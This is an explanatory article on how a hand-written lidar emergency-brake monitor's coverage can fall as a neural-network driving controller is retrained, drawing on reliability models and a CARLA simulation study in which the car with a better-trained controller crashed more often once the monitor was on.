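# Learned controllers and safety monitors: how an error checker can make an autonomous system worse

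## The learned controller and the monitor that checks it

Many safety-critical machines have a main part that does the job and a second, usually much simpler, that stands by in case the first goes wrong. Some pacemakers have a plain hardware circuit behind their complex firmware, and some military aircraft carry a basic "get you home" system behind the full flight software. In an autonomous system, the controller drives or steers, and the monitor checks the controller and can override it. Engineers also call the monitor an error checker or a safety filter. An override, such as emergency braking, is an intervention, and the simpler behaviour that follows it is the fallback. In newer systems the controller is often a neural network, which engineers train on data instead of programming by hand and keep training after the system first runs.

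Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe a car with a minimal version of this arrangement. A single neural network turns sensor readings into driving commands, with no separate perception and planning stages to inspect. The monitor is hand-written code. It uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, which the controller does not use, so one faulty sensor cannot disable both parts. From two successive scans, the monitor tracks the objects ahead and estimates how fast the car is closing on them, then compares the remaining gap with the distance the car needs to stop. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take hold. If the controller lets the gap shrink below the safe minimum without braking, the monitor triggers the emergency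 brake.

The network is one opaque block, so this monitor cannot catch an error inside it. The monitor can react only to what the car is about to do, once there is a hazard, which is a situation in which the controller's behaviour would cause an accident if nothing intervened.

### Why nobody can verify the controller in the usual way

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes how civil aviation verifies conventional software. Engineers write requirements precise enough that a test or a proof can show whether the program meets them. In logic, a requirement has the form "if condition ψ holds when program S starts, then S stops in a state where condition φ holds." Engineers trace each stage of development back to the original requirements, and for the most critical software their tests must exercise every possible outcome of every decision in the code.

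Nobody knows how to write φ for a network that drives from raw sensor data. Goodloe's example is a classifier for pictures of birds, where the engineer may have gigabytes of examples but no definition of a hummingbird. The examples have to serve as the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan, so that specification stays incomplete. Goodloe considers one measure of test thoroughness, whether the inputs activate every artificial neuron, easy to satisfy and not very meaningful. Formal proof also needs a stated property, and researchers keep proving the same few because they know how to state few others. One of these is that a tiny change to an image leaves its label unchanged.

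Retraining adds a second difficulty. Engineers are normally expected to change a safety-critical system as little as possible and to document each change. Manufacturers of autonomous vehicles instead keep training the controller on data from their fleets, and Terrosi and colleagues observe that a new set of network weights comes with no record of how the car's behaviour changed. Manufacturers could not simply stop retraining, because cars on public roads encounter objects that were missing from their training data. The National Academies committee considers collecting such cases and retraining on them a requirement for any system in an open environment.

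The tolerated accident rate is also very low. An error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, whereas the National Academies committee cites failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems that follow current standards. The first figure counts mislabelled pictures and the second counts failures of a whole subsystem, so their ratio means little, but no plausible conversion would close the gap. Road testing does not close it either. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate and a car covers n kilometres without one, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its accident rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below one per 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer would need about 300 million accident-free kilometres, all with the same version of the controller, because strictly speaking any further training would restart the count.

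### What engineers expect from a simple monitor

If the controller alone cannot be trusted enough, the natural response is to add a second line of defence. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call such mechanisms essential for machine-learned perception. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) observe that software engineers accept checkers as self-evidently good practice but argue fiercely over other kinds of redundancy. Popov and Strigini attribute this to "a belief in simplicity". A checker only has to verify a result, which is often easier than producing one. For example, if a program computes an invertible function, the checker can apply the inverse to the output and compare the answer with the original input. The program and the checker differ so much that they seem unlikely to share a mistake.

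The lidar brake has the same appeal. It checks whether something solid lies within stopping distance, which can be specified even though "drive well" cannot. But a monitor can check only the safety requirements that someone has specified. In Goodloe's example, a monitor can check during flight that a learned autopilot stays inside a fixed boundary, but it cannot check that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

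Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, gave the trust in simple second channels a mathematical footing. Their starting point was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its required failure probability was no worse than one in a thousand demands. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design faults at all. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could ever make it fail. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The presence of a fault in the simple channel is a fixed fact about that channel, so a failure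 of the complex channel on a particular demand carries no information about it. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is one in a thousand and pB is, say, one in a hundred, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. We could not multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary, fallible channels this way, because a demand that makes one fail is often hard for the other too.

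The lidar brake does not qualify. Its designers know that it will miss some hazards, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van well inside the stopping distance. So pB equals 1, and the bound falls back to pA, the controller's own failure probability. What remains is an argument from averages. Let h be the number of hazards the controller produces per kilometre, and let C be the monitor's coverage, the share of hazards in which it prevents the accident. Then:

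accident rate = h × (1 − C)

A controller that produces one hazard per 10,000 kilometres, paired with a monitor with 99 percent coverage, would crash once per million kilometres. Testers need far fewer kilometres to estimate the hazard rate h and the coverage C separately than to observe accidents directly. If C depended only on the monitor, a manufacturer could measure it once and then re-estimate only h for each new controller. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory. The formula is correct for any one pairing of controller and monitor, but C also depends on which hazards the controller produces, so a value measured with last year's controller may not hold for this year's.

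### Four outcomes, and the service they leave out

Terrosi and colleagues define four possible outcomes at any moment, based on what the controller would have done alone and how the monitor responded.

| | No accident would follow from the controller's behaviour | An accident would follow from the controller's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stays silent | Safe, no alarm | Accident (missed failure) |
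| Monitor raises an alarm or intervenes | False alarm | Hazard mitigated if in time; otherwise accident (missed failure) |

Popov and Strigini, writing about software in general, define coverage by whether the checker detects the error. For a car, this definition would count detections that come too late to prevent an accident. An emergency brake that fires five metres from a wall at 50 km/h has detected the wall, but the car still hits it. Coverage for a vehicle is therefore the number of accidents the monitor prevents, divided by the number the controller would have caused without it. A missed failure is any hazard that the monitor does not detect, or detects too late.

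The false alarm rate, by contrast, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of moments when no intervention was necessary, so even a tiny rate can matter. A monitor that checks ten times a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent raises an alarm at 36 checks in every hour of safe driving, though one long alarm may account for many of them.

Both measures depend on what would have happened without the monitor. After an emergency stop on a real road, nobody sees whether a crash would have followed, so the stop could be a rescue or a false alarm. A simulator can rerun the trip without the monitor to check. The table also has no cell for accidents that the monitor causes. Braking hard for no reason can get a car hit from behind, which Terrosi and colleagues describe as a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous vehicles.

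The table also doesn't record service, which is the useful work the system delivers. For a car, that means trips completed smoothly and on time. A monitor that holds the brake on permanently prevents every accident the controller could cause, but it also reduces service to zero. Designers have to rule this solution out explicitly. The monitor-design method on LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* page does so by pairing each safety requirement with a "permissiveness" requirement, which ensures that the machine can still reach the states it needs for its work.

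Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turned the distinction into measurements. They give each situation two scores, one for how safe everything that follows will be and one for how far the system gets with its mission. They then compare the system with and without its monitor, averaged over the situations it is likely to meet:

Safety Gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

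Availability Cost = average of (mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it)

Another measure, Residual Hazard, is how much less safe the system is than one whose perception never errs. For the permanently braked car, Residual Hazard is close to zero and Availability Cost equals the full value of the trip.

Designers of real monitors choose a point between that car and one with no monitor. A more sensitive trigger catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which tests monitors for vision-based aircraft landing, describes this tension as the principal challenge of monitoring. The right balance depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention does. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), pilots came to trust Auto GCAS, which takes control of an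 aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground, only because its false alarms were very rare. Lift doors can reopen unnecessarily far more often, because a delayed passenger can nearly always take the stairs.

### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that a monitor "makes things worse" can mean three things. The first is falling coverage, where the monitor prevents a smaller share of the remaining hazards as the controller improves. The second is a less safe vehicle, where the improved controller has more accidents than the old one did with the same monitor, although the monitor still helps. The third is net harm, where the system would do better without a monitor, counting accidents and service together. The figures below are invented, are given per million kilometres, and do not include service.

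| Case | Hazards | Coverage | Missed failures | Accidents the monitor causes | Accidents with monitor | Accidents without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 100 | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Falling coverage only | 60 | 85% | 9 | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| Less safe vehicle | 50 | 70% | 15 | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| Net harm | 2 | 50% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Falling coverage does not by itself make the car less safe, and the car in that row is safer than before. Safety declines only when the missed share, 1 − C, grows by a larger factor than the hazards shrink, as when the missed share in the table triples while the hazards halve. Even then, removing the monitor would raise accidents from 15 to 50. The formula h × (1 − C) cannot produce net harm, because it can never exceed h. Net harm requires a further term for accidents the monitor causes, service lost because of it, or both. It can arise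 even in a car that is safer than ever, as the last row shows, once the controller leaves the monitor almost nothing to prevent.

To show that coverage has fallen, a tester needs at least two versions of the controller, the same unchanged monitor, the same routes and traffic, and enough hazards from each version. Hazards get harder to collect as the controller improves. With 20 hazards and a true coverage of 80 percent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a ten-point drop between versions could easily be chance. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021), in a workshop talk with the same title as their later paper, said that training may raise coverage by removing the failures that the monitor used to miss, or lower it by concentrating the remaining failures where the monitor is useless.

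Coverage figures alone can't show that the vehicle has become less safe. The tester needs accident rates for both controllers, each with and without the monitor, to show that the controller improved, that the vehicle got worse and that the monitor still helped. Coverage may not be the only cause of the drop in safety. A better controller may learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking by the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to later research.

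To show that a monitor does net harm, a tester has to compare the same controller with and without it, in conditions where interventions have their full consequences, including for the traffic behind. Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulation cannot provide this comparison, because they set it up so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. A negative Safety Gain, which Guerin and colleagues' definition allows, would be evidence that the monitor made the system less safe. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) describes how this could happen. False positives may trigger needless actions, or instability, in a system that would otherwise have stayed safe. This mechanism does not show how often such harm occurs. If the harm is partly lost service, the tester also needs a way to weigh delays against injuries. Guerin and colleagues report safety and lost service separately,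 which leaves the weighing to whoever puts the system into use.

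## Why a monitor's coverage depends on the controller

Popov and Strigini argue that a monitor's coverage depends on the controller it checks, so nobody can define coverage without assuming a particular controller or a range of possible ones. Engineers tend to quote coverage as a property of the monitor alone, like the range of its lidar. To show the dependence, Popov and Strigini built a small probability model of missed failures that leaves out false alarms.

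### A model of the pair

In the model, a demand x is everything the controller has to respond to at one moment, including anything it has stored from earlier moments. Q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and these probabilities make up the controller's demand profile.

Nobody knows in advance which demands a new controller will fail on. Popov and Strigini therefore treat development as a random draw from all the controllers the same process could have produced. For a neural network, these would include the networks that training would have produced from other random starting weights. The probability that a controller drawn this way fails on demand x is θ(x). The average of θ(x) over the demand profile is the overall probability of failure, P(failure).

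The checker has its own demand profile because it receives pairs of a demand x and the controller's output y. Two controllers that face identical traffic can therefore send it very different pairs. C(x) is the probability that the checker catches the failure, given that the controller has failed on x. For a vehicle, a controller failure is a hazard, and catching it means preventing the accident.

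C(x) is a probability because controllers can fail on the same demand in different ways. Popov and Strigini illustrate this with a program that computes the sine of x, for x between 0 and 2, to within 5 percent. Their checker raises an alarm if the answer exceeds 1 or exceeds x by more than a small margin. At x = 1.2, the correct answer is about 0.93. The checker catches a version of the program that returns 1.1 but passes one that returns 0.7, which is about 25 percent too low. Whether it catches a failure on this demand therefore depends entirely on which version is running.

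An undetected failure on x requires the controller to fail and the checker to miss it, which happens with probability θ(x) × (1 − C(x)). The average over all demands is:

P(undetected failure) = Σ Q(x) × θ(x) × (1 − C(x))

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high in the same places. The sum can therefore be rewritten as:

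P(undetected failure) = P(failure) × (1 − mean coverage) − cov(θ, C)

Mean coverage here is the average of C(x) over all demands, weighted by how often each demand occurs, not by how often the controller fails on it.

The covariance is positive when the controller fails mostly in situations that the monitor handles well, and fewer failures then get through than the two averages would suggest. It is negative when the failures cluster where the monitor is weak, and more get through. Its sign is unknown beforehand because the controller's failure rate and the monitor's mean coverage don't show how far the controller's failures overlap with the monitor's weaknesses. An engineer who drops the term may overestimate or underestimate the danger, so the simplified formula does not give a safe bound.

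The term is zero if C(x) is the same for every demand. This would be true of a flawless checker that catches every failure, or of a monitor that warns on every input, the extreme case in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). Real monitors catch some kinds of failure much better than others.

The share of real failures that the monitor catches, which is the coverage that matters for safety, follows from the same algebra:

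coverage = mean coverage + cov(θ, C) / P(failure)

Both the covariance and P(failure) change when the controller changes, even if nobody has touched the monitor.

### Three versions of one controller

Suppose a controller produces two kinds of hazard. In kind A, it fails to brake for a stationary vehicle in plain view, and the monitor prevents 95 percent of the resulting accidents. In kind B, it fails to slow down near a parked van, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. The monitor prevents only 20 percent of these accidents. The table gives invented figures for three successive versions of the controller, each driven the same distance on the same roads.

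| Version | Hazards of kind A | Hazards of kind B | Accidents from A | Accidents from B | All accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 16 | 16.5 | 45% |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 41% |

Between versions 1 and 2, coverage falls from 80 to 45 percent and the car becomes safer. The monitor handles each kind of hazard just as well as before. Coverage drops only because the controller no longer produces most of the hazards that were easy to catch, so the drop does not itself make the car less safe.

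Version 3 produces 65 percent fewer hazards than version 1 but has slightly more accidents, because it produces five more hazards of kind B. A hazard of kind B leads to 0.8 accidents on average, compared with 0.05 for kind A. The five extra hazards of kind B therefore add 4 accidents, which is more than the 3.5 prevented by removing 70 hazards of kind A. An engineer who assumed that the 80 percent coverage measured with version 1 still applied would predict 7 accidents for version 3, about a third of the true number.

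Retraining can also raise the monitor's coverage. If it had left all 80 hazards of kind A in place and cut kind B from 20 to 5, the car would have had 8 accidents and coverage would have risen to 91 percent. Total hazards would have fallen by only 15 percent, so a developer who tracks that total would prefer version 3, even though it has two and a half times as many accidents as this car.

To illustrate the effect of the covariance, suppose the car meets 10,000 situations where a hazard of kind A could arise and 10,000 where one of kind B could. Mean coverage is then 57.5 percent for all three versions, the average of 95 and 20 percent.

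| Version | Hazards × (1 − mean coverage) | Covariance, in accidents avoided | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 12.75 | −3.75 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 14.875 | −5.625 | 20.5 |

Version 1 failed mostly where the monitor was strong, and this match prevented 22.5 more accidents than the averages would suggest. Retraining removed the match and made the covariance negative. Popov and Strigini point out that a common way of measuring coverage can mislead testers. They divide situations into classes, measure coverage in each class, and average the results according to how often each class occurs. Here this procedure gives 57.5 percent for every version, which is too low for version 1 and too high for the other two.

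The accident count is the sum, over all kinds of hazard, of each kind's frequency multiplied by the share that the monitor misses. Accidents can therefore rise only if at least one kind becomes more frequent or harder to catch, and only if that change outweighs the gains elsewhere. Otherwise accidents cannot rise, however far coverage falls. In the example, with 24 hazards of kind B, version 3 would still have been slightly safer than version 1.

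A hazard can become harder to catch without becoming more frequent. Suppose version 2 still produced 10 hazards of kind A and 20 of kind B, but approached parked vans so fast that the monitor could no longer stop the car in time for any of the pedestrians. It would then have 20.5 accidents, as many as version 3, even though the number of hazards of each kind had not changed. Splitting kind B into slow and fast approaches would show the difference. If the kinds were split until each contained one exact demand and one exact response, the monitor would either catch the failure or miss it, and only the frequencies could change.

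### Which improvements are certain to help

Popov and Strigini identify one class of program change that cannot make the whole system less reliable. The new version must succeed on some demands where the old one failed, and fail on none that the old one handled correctly. They give an example of a bug fix that does not meet this condition. A programmer removes a fault whose effects the checker used to detect, but introduces another that the checker cannot detect. The program may then fail less often while the system fails more often.

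Their model also implies that the controller must not start producing different wrong outputs on the demands it still fails on, because the checker may miss the new ones. In a car, the retrained controller must also not get into different situations. The model treats Q(x) as fixed, but a controller that drives faster or follows more closely changes the demands it faces a second later. Even if all these conditions hold, the gain can be zero, since the monitor may already have been catching every failure that the new version avoids.

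Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that affect its response to many demands, so developers cannot confine the change to the cases they wanted to improve. They can rerun old test scenarios, but these are only a sample of the demands on which a new failure could appear. In conventional code, a programmer who corrects one line can sometimes show that the rest of the program behaves as before.

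A monitor's coverage stays the same when the failure rate changes if every kind of failure becomes rarer or more common in the same proportion. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer that cosmic rays occasionally disturb. Engineers can expose it to much stronger radiation of the same mix to collect failures quickly. They can reasonably trust the coverage they measure, because the stronger beam makes faults more frequent without changing which faults occur. The estimate can still be wrong, for example if the stronger beam causes a second fault before the computer has dealt with the first, or if the computer later runs different software. There is no similar reason to expect training to change a controller's failures proportionally, because developers add examples of particular failures to reduce those failures more than others.

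There is some evidence from ordinary software that run-time checks help better programs less. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005) applied checks to thousands of programs that contestants had written to the same specifications, and reported the results in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*. The checks were most effective for unreliable programs and brought relatively little benefit to the more reliable ones. Because different people wrote these programs, the result does not show what happens as a single program improves. Terrosi and colleagues later measured a fall in coverage across versions of a single learned controller in a driving simulator.

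### Programs written separately still fail together

The model grew out of a 1980s dispute about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Its appeal depended on the assumption that versions written independently would also fail independently. If so, two versions that each fail on one demand in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

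The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

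Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed. Even if each program had failed independently on 1 percent of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, an input on which eight or more failed would turn up only about once in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment.

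Most of the students had worked in computing for only a few months, so the effect may differ in size for professional teams. Knight and Leveson also counted programs as failing together even if their wrong answers differed, and comparing outputs would expose some of those cases. Neither limitation explains why the failures coincided. In a questionnaire, the students gave strikingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been most difficult.

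Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what shared difficulty does to the probabilities. They introduced the function θ(x) that Popov and Strigini later used, and defined it as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If two programs come from this population by independent draws, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is:

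P(both fail) = P(failure)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Independent development therefore leads to independent failures only if all inputs are equally hard, which is unlikely for any interesting program. Suppose no program fails on 99 percent of inputs, and a tenth of programs fail on each of the remaining 1 percent. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand on average, as in the earlier calculation, but two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent.

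Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as an axiom. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the cost of writing several versions used to be a major obstacle, but people have begun to experiment with many versions now that language models write programs cheaply. Eckhardt and Lee's result also applies to these versions if it is harder for the models to write code that handles some inputs correctly than others.

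Two versions drawn from the same population do no better on average than if they failed independently, because the variance of θ cannot be negative. A controller and its monitor can do better than independence, as version 1 of the example did, because they do different jobs and the covariance of θ and C can therefore take either sign. But Popov and Strigini consider asymmetric pairs no easier to assess than symmetric ones. In both arrangements, improving one part can make the whole system worse if that part's remaining or new failures occur where the other part is also weak.

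### Does a simple checker make different mistakes?

Defenders of checkers can reply that a checker does a different and easier job than a second version of the program. Wasserman and Blum, quoted by Popov and Strigini, argued in 1997 that a faulty checker "may reasonably be expected to make different errors" from the program it checks. Popov and Strigini answer that equally reasonable judgments about separately written programs turned out to be wrong. Their answer is a good reason to demand evidence, but it does not show that Wasserman and Blum were wrong about checkers.

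Popov and Strigini's distinction between complete and partial checkers raises a more serious difficulty. A complete checker is specified to detect every wrong output, so it misses a failure only if someone made a mistake in building it. Wasserman and Blum's argument is strong in that case. A partial checker misses some failures by design. The sine checker contains no mistakes, yet it still passes the answer 0.7. Similarly, an emergency brake that watches only the gap ahead will not react when the controller pulls out in front of a car approaching from the side, however carefully its designers wrote the code. Because these gaps are part of the specification, a partial checker's coverage depends on how many of the controller's failures fall into them, even if the checker and controller make different mistakes.

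The controller and the monitor can also fail in the same situations even if they share no code. A pedestrian behind a van is invisible to both a camera and a lidar on the same car, since both need a line of sight. The separate lidar that Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor would not help. Knight and Leveson mention a similar case in hardware, an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

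*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that is itself a learned model. It takes the same inputs as the component it checks and predicts how risky that component's output is. Such a monitor could learn that foggy images tend to produce dangerous errors and raise an alarm in fog, even though the fog obscures its input too. But if a faulty sensor drops a cyclist from an otherwise normal image, the input gives neither the monitor nor the component any sign that something is missing. If developers also train both on the same data, both may have failed to learn about the same rare situations.

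A check can lose its value even when it has a separate display and a human to read it. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve received the command to close but stayed open. The control room display showed that the system had sent the command, not the valve's actual position, and this led the operators to make wrong decisions. Similarly, a car's monitor that inferred from the controller's brake command that the car was slowing down would be wrong whenever the command had no effect.

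Separate sensors and separate methods are still worth having because each removes some causes that could make the controller and monitor fail together, but they don't determine whether the covariance is positive or negative. Training may worsen the covariance, plausibly because developers and monitor designers start from the same list of obvious dangers. A stationary car in plain view, for example, is easy to specify for the monitor and easy to collect as a training example. The controller may therefore improve first on hazards that the monitor already caught, as version 2 did in the example. This is a guess about how people work, and a manufacturer who trained the controller on failures the monitor missed could push the covariance the other way.

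### Is the effect emergent?

Systems engineers often call a failure emergent if it appears in the assembled system and nobody predicted it from the parts. In his talk *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby contrasts emergent properties with resultant ones, which follow straightforwardly from the parts. In strong emergence, the behaviour of the whole affects the parts, as when a flock flows around an obstacle and each bird responds to its neighbours. In weak emergence, an engineer can compute the behaviour of the whole from the parts, but only by simulating it, because no accurate description is simpler than the system itself. Rushby suspects that much of the talk about emergence has little substance, and he considers a property emergent only until someone learns to explain it, after which it is resultant.

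By that standard, falling coverage is resultant in Popov and Strigini's model. Anyone who knows how often each demand occurs, how often the controller fails on it, and how often the monitor catches those failures can calculate the accident rate, as in the three-version example. Describing the result also requires no new vocabulary, because the accidents of version 3 are hazards that the monitor missed. By contrast, a phantom traffic jam, one of Rushby's examples, is a standing wave, which is not a kind of property that a single car has.

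An engineer who has only a hazard rate and a coverage figure obtained with another controller cannot derive the accident rate of the new pair, because the new coverage could in principle be anything from 0 to 100 percent. To that engineer, the rise in accidents with version 3 would look emergent, although a table of hazards by kind would have predicted it.

Rushby also describes how a system can fail when every part is correct. Engineers verify that parts A and B together have one required property and that A and C together have another, but overlook that some behaviour of C disturbs the interaction between A and B. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. Similarly, a retrained controller can pass its own tests with a better score than its predecessor while the monitor still meets its specification, and the car can still have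 more accidents because no requirement covers the overlap between the controller's failures and the monitor's.

Hugues and Cancila call a property emergent if the original test specifications did not include it, a definition they take from the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis and colleagues. By this definition, a fall in coverage would be emergent for a manufacturer who never planned to measure it, and would stop being emergent once the test plan included it. The definition helps find gaps in a test plan but doesn't help predict whether coverage will fall.

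In practice, developers of a neural network cannot write down θ(x) and have to run the network to find out where it fails. Feedback makes this harder, because an emergency stop changes where the car is and what traffic is around it, so the controller's next demand depends on what the monitor has just done. The demand profile Q(x), which is treated as fixed in the model, therefore depends partly on how the controller and monitor behave together. The formula still holds once the resulting profile has been measured, but measuring it requires running both together, which is close to what Rushby means by weak emergence.

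## A driving simulation in which a better controller made the car less safe

In Popov and Strigini's model, a better controller can make a car less safe, but the model cannot show whether training a real network ever has this effect. Terrosi and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and presented the results at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, in Munich in September 2022. They had found no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects the monitor that checks it. They wanted to know whether they could observe the effect and, if so, which aspects of the training, the traffic or the monitor's design contributed to it.

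### The car and its test trips

The car drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city streets built for training and testing self-driving software. Terrosi and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward for acting well. Their algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), trains two networks together. One network chooses an action and the other estimates the reward that will follow, and training shifts the first towards actions with a high estimated reward. DDPG suits driving because it can output any steering angle within a range, whereas many other methods choose from a short list of actions.

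They saved the controller at five stages of training and called the versions C1 to C5. Higher-numbered versions had more training but did not necessarily drive better. The monitor, the hand-written lidar brake described earlier, stayed the same throughout.

Each trip started at one of 150 places in the simulated city and led through 15 others chosen at random. The default traffic consisted of 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Three harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both. Four random seeds for each combination of starting place and traffic level gave 2,400 scenarios, 600 at each level. Every version of the controller drove all of them. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

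### Replaying each crash with the monitor switched on

To find out whether a monitor prevents a crash, testers need to recreate the situation just before the crash. Repeating the whole trip with the monitor on would not show this, because a false alarm in the first minute might slow the car enough that it reaches a junction after the other vehicle has gone. The crash would then not happen, even though the monitor had never dealt with the hazard.

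Terrosi and colleagues first ran each trip without the monitor and recorded the starting conditions and every command the controller gave. They then replayed the same commands with the monitor running. The simulation advanced in fixed steps of a tenth of a second, which kept the timing of the two runs identical. They logged the monitor's alerts but kept its brake disconnected until two seconds before the recorded crash. If the car then avoided the collision, they ended the run and counted a successful intervention.

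They based the two seconds on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, its reaction time and its braking distance. At that speed a car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. It needs about 14 of them to stop, as in the earlier example, which leaves the monitor roughly one second to react.

The two-second rule also determines what counts as a false alarm. An alert 2.5 seconds before a crash counts as false, even if the monitor has detected the vehicle that the car is about to hit. If the alert persists, the brake still fires half a second later. But a monitor that could brake earlier might have prevented some of the crashes that this one missed, so the coverage figures partly reflect the rule.

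### Fewer crashes alone, more with the monitor

These are the results at the default traffic level.

| Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Training did not improve the controller steadily, and C2 drove better than C3 and C4. The two best versions, C2 and C5, give the most informative comparison. C5 crashed 42 percent less often than C2 when both drove without the monitor, but slightly more often when both drove with it.

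With C2, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre and missed 0.12. With C5, it prevented about 0.165 and missed 0.125. The extra training thus reduced the crash rate of the controller without the monitor by 0.21 per kilometre, but the net reduction came entirely from crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

The pattern was the same at the other traffic levels, and the rise was larger there.

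| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 (−42%) | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 (+4%) |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 → 0.32 (−33%) | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 (+14%) |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 → 0.51 (−26%) | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 (+18%) |
| Both doubled | 0.74 → 0.55 (−26%) | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 (+14%) |

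With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26 percent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both did. The monitor missed 40 percent of hazards with C5, compared with 25 percent with C2. This increase, by a factor of 1.6, outweighed the drop in the number of hazards, which was by a factor of about 1.35.

The car with C5 and the monitor crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the four levels. An engineer who had measured coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same with C5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

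The monitor was still worth having because it reduced crashes with every version of the controller, and by more than half even with C5. Training also helped overall. At every traffic level, C5 with the monitor was safer than C1 with it, by 16 to 45 percent, and also had fewer crashes than C4 with it.

The comparison with C2 matters because a manufacturer might test each new controller without the monitor and release only those that beat the current one. It would replace C1 with C2, reject C3 and C4, and then replace C2 with C5. The last update would look like a clear improvement in the tests, but the cars would crash more often with the monitor on.

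The effect also appeared once between consecutive versions of the controller. With twice as many pedestrians, C4 crashed 6 percent less often than C3 without the monitor, but 7 percent more often than C3 when both had it.

Coverage depended much more on the version of the controller than on the traffic. When the number of vehicles doubled from the default level, C5 on its own crashed far more often, but coverage rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.60. Terrosi and colleagues had noted in advance that conditions harder for the controller need not be harder for the monitor. Heavier traffic is therefore not enough to test a monitor's weak points.

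### How certain the results are

Each crash rate with the monitor is the product of two figures that Terrosi and colleagues had rounded to two decimals. At the default level, rounding alone could explain the rise from 0.120 for C2 to 0.125 for C5, since C2's unrounded rate could be as high as 0.124 and C5's as low as 0.121. Rounding cannot explain the rises at the other three levels.

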